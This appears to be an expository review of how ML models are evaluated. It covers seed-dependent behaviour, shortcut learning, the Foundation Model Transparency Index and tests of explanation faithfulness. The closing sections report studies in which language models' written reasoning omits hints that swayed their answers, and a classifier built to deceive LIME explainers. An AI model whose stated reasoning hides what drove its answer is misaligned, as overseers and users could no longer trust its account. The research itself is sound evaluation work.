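A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 88.1% to 91.9%. Marx and colleagues suggest using such intervals to set ε, so that the set is likely to include whichever model performs best in use. A margin of two percentage points would be reasonable here and would raise the maximum disagreement with the 90% model to 220 cases.

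When two models take the same test, only the cases on which they disagree help to rank them. The more often they disagree, the harder they are to rank, because one needs a larger lead before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On a test of 1,000 cases, if they disagree on 20, the lead has to be about 9 cases (1.96 × √20), or 0.9 percentage points. If they disagree on 200, it has to be about 28 cases, or 2.8 percentage points.

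A system can score 90% on a 1,000-question test by getting any 100 answers wrong, and there are more than 10¹³⁹ possible sets of 100 wrong answers. Any realistic training method would produce at most a tiny fraction of these sets, but the score alone doesn't rule out any of them.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the smaller version of BERT, a Google language model, the same additional training 1,000 times. The 15% of runs that scored best on one set of held-out data were only 0.09% better than average on another, so choosing the run with the best score brought almost no improvement. For the larger version of BERT, the estimated true variation between runs was ten times as great, and runs that did better on one set were more likely to do better on the other.

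A larger test reduces sampling error, but models with equal scores can still give different answers. With 100,000 cases, the standard error falls to about a tenth of a percentage point, yet two models that are both exactly 90% accurate could disagree on 20,000 of those cases.

### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Training a neural network usually starts from random internal values and goes through the training examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Developers rarely care which seed they use, since test scores are much the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the choice of seed can matter a great deal once conditions change. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary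 test data but behave differently elsewhere.

Their simplest illustration is a simulated epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal the growth rate but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. In the standard epidemic equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. A forecaster's program will return one answer or the other depending on where it starts its search.

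D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the seed. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet benchmark, on badly degraded versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
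| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies' scores varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. The effect was much weaker for brightness and ObjectNet. Even with equal scores and no change in conditions, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs on average. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51% of images, partly because accuracy was low and two copies can be wrong in different ways when there are many possible labels.

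In a medical example from the same study, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random values at the start of their final stage of training. Two that the researchers compared closely had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. A clinic with the fifth type could receive a well-calibrated model or a badly calibrated one, and the standard test would not have revealed which.

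Flawed data can also make a model fail, but then the models from every training run should tend to share the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the data, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. With underspecification, a sounder model would have scored just as well, and the developer got a less sound one by chance.

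Later work has confirmed the pattern and started to find its limits. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the models' initial values and the order of their training data. Neither change affected accuracy on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar data, accuracy most often differed by at least 10% between runs, and the largest difference exceeded 90%.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of language models trained from scratch, with nine new seeds for each of five model sizes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how closely such runs agree in predicting the next word. The runs first became more alike, then drew apart, and then slowly converged again, except in the smallest models. Larger models converged again faster. Agreement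 also came sooner for common words than for rare ones. Larger scale may therefore reduce the differences between runs, at least for everyday text. However, the largest models in *PolyPythias* have only 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and repeating the experiment with a leading model would mean paying to train it again for every seed.

Models from different developers can differ more. Sun and Toneva compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the models' internal processing averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the families use different mechanisms for the task.

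### Shortcuts in language and medical imaging

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test data but fails when conditions change. The best-documented cases come from language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced how one shortcut arises:

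1. To create the data, crowd workers read a sentence such as "Two dogs are running through a field". They then write one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false.
2. Many workers save time with the same habits. To write a false sentence, they often add a word like "nobody", "no" or "never".
3. A model trained on these pairs can learn that "nobody" signals a contradiction, whatever the first sentence says.
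4. The test pairs come from the same process, so the rule works there too and raises the model's score.

The rule fails on a pair such as "The shop is empty" and "There is nobody in the shop", where the first sentence implies the second.

To test how well such clues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the second sentence alone. It was right 67% of the time on the SNLI dataset and about 53% of the time on MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 34% and 35%. The best of three full models, which used both sentences, scored 86.5% on SNLI. Its accuracy was 93.4% on the pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got right, but 72.7% on the rest. Some of this gap may reflect harder sentences, and 72.7% is still far better than guessing. The full model probably combined shortcuts with some real comparison of the two sentences.

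The seed can determine which of these a model relies on. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of pairs designed to defeat a different shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies. The more successful group used sentence structure, while the other treated sentences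 more or less as unordered collections of words.

Newer data have the same weakness. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that one-sentence classifiers also do well on pairs written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tested a training method that gives less weight to examples a one-sentence model can already answer. The paper argues that this makes a model rely less on shortcuts, but the method changed accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, so the ordinary score alone would barely show the difference.

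*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with one or more medical images, then repeated the test without the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's score fell from 80.89% to 67.56%. Models with similar scores on the full questions scored very differently without the images. A high score without images shows that the ordinary score is poor evidence of an ability to read medical images. It does not by itself prove that a model uses shortcuts, because a good doctor could also answer some of the questions from the text.

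### What testing under changed conditions can and cannot find

A defender of behavioural testing can point out that researchers found nearly all of these differences by testing. They pixelated photographs, tried a new camera, swapped subjects with objects and removed images, then compared the scores. On this view, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how a system works, but a wide enough range of tests would be a good one. If two systems behave identically in every situation they will ever be used in, a hidden difference between them will never cause an error.

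Much of this reply is right. HANS revealed differences between copies of BERT that the ordinary test did not, and a developer could use it to choose among them. Testing can also lead to a repair. D'Amour and colleagues examined a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and suspected that it relied on when staff ordered blood tests, which can differ between hospitals. When they shifted the recorded times, the model's performance fell, by different amounts for different training runs. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a version without the time of day, and it performed just as well on ordinary data, so the dependence had been unnecessary.

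However, somebody has to think of the condition before testing it. McCoy and colleagues could use HANS because its designers already suspected particular shortcuts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, observe that people often discover such flaws "manually by chance or intuition", and hope that inspecting a model's internals will eventually make the search more systematic.

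Passing one test is also weak evidence that a system will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 language-inference models a series of tests involving spelling mistakes, negation, numerical reasoning and other changes. The models' scores on different tests were mostly weakly correlated, except where two tests targeted the same weakness. Evaluators also cannot test every combination of conditions, since just twenty conditions that may each be present or absent make over a million combinations.

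Testers can avoid relying on their own imagination by collecting data from elsewhere, which will differ in ways that occur in practice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with chest X-rays from three institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. But outside data can contain the same shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined models whose developers had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another. A model could score well by recognizing the source of an image instead of the disease. The researchers found that such shortcuts can also work on external data, and warned that an external test alone may not expose them. An evaluator who also takes X-rays of infected and uninfected people from separate sources could give the model another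 high score for recognizing the source.

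## Measuring what developers disclose

A model that recognizes the source of an X-ray instead of the disease can pass an external test. But anyone who knows that the model's X-rays of infected and uninfected people came from different sources has good reason to suspect a shortcut. Usually only the developer can supply that information. A disclosure score measures how much such information the developer has made public.

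Developers publish information about their AI systems in several kinds of document. A model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it and how. Companies that sell large language models also publish technical reports and "system cards", which deal mainly with safety tests. The contents vary so much that the existence of a document is little evidence of how much it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, had not published a full set of basic facts about their main models, such as size and architecture. Many of the six do publish a model card or technical report.

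### How the index turns documents into a score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, now in its third edition, comes from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, like the ones behind today's chatbots. The index scores one leading model from each company, in five steps:

1. The researchers write 100 questions, called indicators, each with a rule for earning one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards.
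2. They collect evidence. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports on themselves. For six others, the researchers searched the companies' public documents with help from an AI agent.
3. Two researchers independently give each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Each company sees its draft scores and can correct them or add information. This stage raised scores by 9.71 points on average.
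5. The points add up to a total out of 100.

Two people who each awarded points at random to 40% of the indicators would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), so 89.4% is good agreement. It shows that the scorers read the rules the same way, but they could still have missed evidence. For the six companies that did not write reports, the AI agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. A zero can therefore mean that a company published nothing or that nobody found what it published.

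### From evidence to a point

The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows how the scorers reached each decision. Indicator 25 covers whether the developer discloses who provided the computing hardware for the model.

- **Rule:** The developer can name its own computers, a cloud company or a national supercomputer. If there were several providers, it must make a reasonable effort to describe how the hardware was divided among them.
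- **Evidence:** One public announcement said that Anthropic had chosen Google Cloud as its cloud provider. Another named Amazon Web Services as its primary training partner. Anthropic added that further details were confidential.
- **Decision:** 0. The announcements did not make clear whose hardware had trained Claude Opus 4.

The rule's one-sentence sample answer is, "Compute is provided by Google Cloud Platform." Nine of the 13 companies earned this point.

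The next indicator covers how much energy the final training run used. A developer can earn the point by giving a figure and explaining how it measured or estimated it. If a cloud company holds the necessary data, the developer can also earn the point by explaining what information it lacks and why. This is fair to developers, who can't publish what they don't know, but two companies can earn the point when only one has told readers how much energy it used. Anthropic scored 0 on this indicator because it described the information as proprietary.

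### The 2025 results

The average score was 40.69. IBM had the highest score in the index's history, at 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Then came Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). Midjourney and xAI tied for last place at 14. (Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 produce the published average.)

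Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. They earned 27% of the available points for these resources, compared with 46% for the model and its release and 49% for its use. IBM earned all 34 resource points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends heavily on each company's own choices, since companies in the same industry face many of the same pressures. The researchers also found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most, so a model's capability does not reliably indicate how much its developer discloses.

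Publishing a model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training produces) does not guarantee a high score. The five companies that did so averaged 50, and the other eight averaged 35. But three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, scored 32 or less, and the company Writer came second without publishing its weights.

### Has disclosure declined?

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
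|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The sharp rise and the later sharp fall in the table each coincided with a change in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, in which each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some rules also became stricter. For example, a developer could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

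The mix of companies changed as well. The four companies first scored in 2025 averaged 21.5. Among the nine scored in both years, the average fell by five or six points, about a third of the overall drop of 17. Changes within that group varied widely, with Mistral losing 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

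### Disclosing performance and revealing how a model works

Publishing an accuracy figure counts as disclosure, which makes it easy to confuse a well-documented model with one that people understand. Companies are much readier to publish test results than anything that would help a reader to interpret them:

| What the company discloses | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
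| A detailed description of the model's architecture | 5 |
| The model's weights | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| The overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Midjourney was the only company that reported no capability results. Wan and colleagues point out that such results help sell a product, whereas publishing evidence of risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

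To earn the point for capability results, a developer must test the model before release and publish the results at release. Poor results earn the same point as good ones, which is reasonable in a measure of disclosure. It is useful for a buyer to know that a model is poor, and an index that gave more points for better results would discourage developers from publishing bad ones.

A published accuracy figure can be hard to interpret without the missing items in the table. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 300 of which were in the model's training data. The model answers those 300 correctly from memory and gets 60% of the other 700 right. Its published accuracy would be (300 + 420)/1,000, or 72%, although it can answer only 60% of questions it has not seen. A reader who knew about the overlap could allow for it, but none of the 13 companies reports it adequately.

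Even full documentation would not explain how a trained model reaches its outputs. A single model card could have described all 50 copies of ResNet-50 in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, because the differences between them lay in their weights. Publishing a model's millions of weights lets researchers investigate how it works, but does not itself explain it.

### Scoring the documents of medical devices

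Researchers have used similar methods on medical AI, checking the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) published summaries of authorized devices against a list of items. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* recorded whether the summaries mentioned statistical measures such as sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and calibration, and separately whether they mentioned clinical measures such as survival, time to treatment and cost. This separation is useful because a device can detect a disease accurately without improving anyone's health, for instance if doctors would have found the same cases in time without it.

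Only three of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The paper relied on an automated search for published studies and on links from the FDA's summaries to a register of clinical trials, so it could have missed some studies. Its count also differs from a disclosure score, which is zero when a summary omits a result, whether the manufacturer kept the result private or never ran the test. Better disclosure could help only in the first case.

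Basic accuracy figures are often missing too, at least for products that vets use. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* scored commercial veterinary AI on disclosure, weighting the scores by clinical risk. Tools that interpret medical images averaged 13.1%. Generative tools and "ambient" ones, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, averaged 1.8%, with a median of zero. Among companies selling imaging tools, 63.2% disclosed no specific accuracy measures such as sensitivity, compared with 97.9% of those selling generative or ambient tools. These rates should not be applied to devices for human patients, which go through a different approval process. Still, they show that a company can sell a diagnostic product without publishing how often it is right, whereas 12 of the 13 foundation model developers published this in some form.

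### Publication without proof

Indicator 34 covers the cost of building a model. IBM earned the point by stating that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the main training run. The scorers could check that the answer was specific enough, but the published procedure includes no step for comparing it with IBM's accounts, so an equally specific false figure would also have earned the point.

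This is less of a problem when other people can check what a developer publishes. If a developer releases the code and prompts for a test, anyone with access to the model can rerun the test, and the index has separate indicators for this. But outsiders have no comparable way to verify a model's cost or the energy used to train it, so a point on those indicators shows only that the company has made a claim.

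Critics have also argued that companies can raise their scores by producing more paperwork. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, made this argument against the 2023 edition, predicting that large companies would hire people to write a document for every item on the list, useful or not, and that small research groups would fall behind. The critics had a stake because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an openly released model that they thought the index had underrated, or belonged to institutions involved in it. But some of their complaints were easy to check. For example, the index had marked BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned its computing hardware, although the information was in the model's research paper.

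The 2025 results partly support the prediction. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers. But IBM also disclosed facts on six indicators where no other company did, including the sources of its licensed data, so its score doesn't come only from following the format. The companies that wrote reports may also be more open in general. On six indicators that depend on things anyone can see, such as published weights or terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. That gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that effort spent on the report accounts for a good part of the total difference.

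### One point for everything

OpenAI and DeepSeek finished three points apart, at 35 and 32, but they disclosed very different things:

| Group of indicators | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Computing power | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Risks | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Monitoring after release | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

According to Wan and colleagues' figures, the two companies received different marks on 47 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned 25 points that DeepSeek missed, DeepSeek earned 22 that OpenAI missed, and they had only ten in common. A researcher who wants to study a model's workings would learn far more from DeepSeek, and a company worried about misuse would learn more from OpenAI, but neither could tell this from the totals.

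EleutherAI objected that the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave only three points out of 100 for releasing a model's weights and training data, which many researchers consider the core of transparency. GPT-4 scored 48% that year although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. The index's researchers have since tightened the rules. Lambert (2023), who wrote the critique *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, was among the outside reviewers of the 2025 indicators. OpenAI now scores zero for information about the model, but releasing the weights is still worth one point, the same as publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did.

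Unequal weights would not remove the difficulty, because somebody would have to choose them and different readers need different things. The index's scores for separate groups of indicators are therefore more useful than its total. The total also takes no account of why a company withholds information. Google argues that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Whether or not the argument is right, Google gets the same zero as a company that gives no reason.

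### Whether anyone can use what is published

A developer satisfies an indicator when the information is public, even if the intended reader would never find it or could not understand it. Expert researchers searching for specific facts for the index still overlooked relevant information that an AI agent found. A patient or a small business would probably miss more.

Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, hypothesize that the FDA's device summaries can be full of technical and procedural detail while giving outsiders little help in judging whether a device is fair. They say this still needs testing. Such a summary would score high on a checklist, and adding more detail could raise its score while making it harder to use.

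Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, propose starting with who will read a disclosure and what decision it should inform. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it; the organization publishes its own recommendations on disclosure.) They give the example of Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers recognize similar threats. The index's results fit the idea that readers' needs matter. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. Four companies are too few to establish this, and one of them, Amazon,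 scored only 39. An evaluator would have to test what the intended readers can do with a disclosure to find out whether it works for them.

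## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Readers may find an explanation clear and helpful even when it is false. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that their debts counted most against them, when its model gave most weight to their postcode. The applicant might pay off a debt before applying again, which would make little difference.

Three separate comparisons are relevant here:

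- Accuracy compares the model with the world. Did the people whom the model approved repay their loans?
- Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Did debts really count most in the model's calculation?
- Plausibility compares the explanation with what people find convincing. Do debts sound like a good reason to refuse a loan?

*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) drew on fifteen surveys and sorted their criteria in much the same way, into those about the model, the explanation and the user. It found no threshold for an acceptable score on any criterion, so a developer who reports that an explanation is 90% faithful has no agreed standard to meet.

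### A faithful explanation of a bad model

An evaluator can test the faithfulness of a surrogate model, like the ones LIME fits, by running it and the complex model on the same cases and counting how often their outputs match, whether or not those outputs are correct.

Suppose a model answers yes or no to 1,000 cases and is 70% accurate, and a surrogate agrees with it in 95% of them. The two disagree on 50 cases, and on a yes-or-no question exactly one of them must be right each time. The surrogate's own accuracy depends on where those 50 cases fall:

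| Where the two disagree | Surrogate's correct answers | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only on cases the model got right | 700 − 50 = 650 | 65% |
| Equally on cases it got right and wrong | 700 − 25 + 25 = 700 | 70% |
| Only on cases the model got wrong | 700 + 50 = 750 | 75% |

If the model's accuracy is *a* and the surrogate agrees with the model at a rate of *f*, the surrogate's accuracy lies between *a* − (1 − *f*) and *a* + (1 − *f*), as long as these stay between 0 and 100%. An explanation can be 95% faithful and still describe a model that is wrong in 30% of cases. An explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes, so they don't count as faults in the explanation.

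The surrogate's accuracy is also a poor measure of its faithfulness, because equally accurate models can disagree on many cases. If the surrogate and the model are each 70% accurate, they may agree on 40% to 100% of cases.

### How surrogate agreement misleads

Agreement, like accuracy, can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. If the bank's model refuses 95% of applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" agrees with it 95% of the time. An evaluator can allow for this by measuring agreement separately for approvals and refusals.

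Agreement on outputs also doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same inputs as the model. In the earlier example, where the applicants with high incomes were also the ones with large savings, a surrogate based on savings would agree perfectly with a model based on income, but it would give the wrong reason for the model's decisions.

Methods like LIME can also be fooled, because they fit the surrogate to artificially altered copies of a case and assume that the model treats these copies as it treats real cases. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real people by race alone but used a harmless feature for any case that looked artificial. LIME's explanations pointed to the harmless feature.

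### Removing the features said to matter

Another test intervenes on the model's inputs. For an image classifier, it works like this:

1. The explanation method ranks the pixels by importance.
2. The evaluator blanks out the top 10%, for example by turning them grey.
3. The evaluator runs the model again and records how far its output changes.
4. The evaluator repeats this with a random 10% of the pixels and compares the two changes.

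If the explanation is faithful, blanking the pixels it ranks highest should change the output much more than blanking random ones. This test assumes the model handles a partly blank image normally. But classifiers can behave very differently on damaged images, as the copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated ones, so some of the change may come from the damage itself. Random blanking controls for this only roughly, because scattered grey dots and one large grey patch are different kinds of damage.

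The test can also miss features that serve as backups for each other. Suppose a model approves anyone who has a high income or large savings. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged. An evaluator who removes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though they are the only features the model uses.

Swapping a feature for a realistic alternative damages the input less than blanking it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a test of this kind on the X-ray models that had learned to recognize the source of an image. Explanations of those models had highlighted laterality markers, the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right. Researchers swapped the markers between an image the model classified as positive and one it classified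 as negative. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which is good evidence that the models used the markers.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the problem of unfamiliar, damaged inputs. The evaluator blanks the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Since the new model is trained on images with blank patches, the unfamiliarity of the patches should no longer cause errors. They found that several popular explanation methods did no better in this test than choosing pixels at random.

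However, the new model may not work like the old one. Suppose again that income and savings always go together, and that the original model uses only income, so an explanation that names income is faithful. When the evaluator removes income and retrains, the new model learns to use savings and is just as accurate, so income appears unimportant and the explanation appears wrong. The test shows whether the remaining data are enough to predict the answer, not which features the original model used.

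The position of the blanks can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation method highlights the ears in pictures of cats and the nose in pictures of dogs, the new model can learn to tell the animals apart by where the grey patch is. Its accuracy will then stay high even though the evaluator has removed the pixels that mattered.

### Randomizing the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model has learned. To check this, an evaluator erases what the model learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, then applies the explanation method again. If the new explanation looks much like the old one, the method can't have been describing how the trained model works. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed this test in 2018, found that some popular methods highlighted nearly the same pixels in both cases. The highlighted areas often followed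 the outlines of objects, so they looked sensible to people.

This test is better at ruling out bad methods than at identifying good ones, because a method can pass without explaining anything about the model. For example, a method that scattered random dots over the image, using the model's weights as the random seed, would pass easily because randomizing the weights would completely change the picture. The result also depends on how the evaluator measures similarity, since two maps that look alike to a person may differ considerably pixel by pixel.

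### Comparing an explanation with a planted mechanism

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows how the model really works. An evaluator can avoid this by building a model with a known mechanism and checking whether the explanation method finds it. Sun and Toneva's hard-coded networks, some of which sort a list and some of which count, would be suitable for this. (Auditors use a similar idea when they practise on models with planted behaviours.)

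An evaluator can be less sure of the mechanism when the model learns it from data. For example, an evaluator could add a white square to every X-ray from an infected patient and train a model on the result. The model would probably learn to look for the square, but it might also use real signs of disease. If the explanation highlighted the lungs as well, the evaluator could not tell whether the explanation was wrong without checking how the model responds to X-rays with the square removed.

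The other difficulty is that success may not carry over to ordinary models. Evaluators tend to plant mechanisms that are simple enough to describe, such as a reliance on a white square in one corner of the image. A method that finds the square may fail when a model combines faint patterns from across the whole image.

### Hints and the written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. It is tempting to read this text as an explanation of the answer. Researchers most often test its faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following procedure:

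1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes this is the answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. For these cases only, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

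The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints in a prompt could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 openly released models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

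The acknowledgement rate varied greatly with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Young also got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. He suggests this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the hints and the judge are the same.

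Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His second procedure searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Model | Accuracy without hints | Faithfulness rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithfulness rate, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90.9% | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 68.3% | 98.9% |
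| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 73.3% | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8% | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place to first when the judge changes, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth, although Young describes the ranking of models as stable. For the professor hint, the two procedures gave overall faithfulness rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then gives other grounds for the answer. A search for phrases counts this as faithful, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not.

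Which text the user can see also matters. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

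### What the hint test misses

A model can switch to the hinted option by coincidence. With four options, a model that is unsure and picks a different answer at random the second time has a one-in-three chance of choosing the hinted one. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint would then be accurate. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is much less likely, and including only those the model answers correctly without the hint.

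Reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied the hint test to three small models and found that for at least 80% of the answers that the hint influenced, the reasoning did not mention it. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to it. For example, a hint might lead a model to write down only the facts that favour the hinted option. The answer would then depend on those facts, but the text would not show why the model had selected them.

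Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish reasoning that is causally faithful, meaning the answer depends on it, from reasoning that is faithful as an explanation, meaning it reflects how the model reached its decision. A user who wants to know whether flattery swayed a model needs the second kind of faithfulness, and replacing the reasoning with dots can't establish it.

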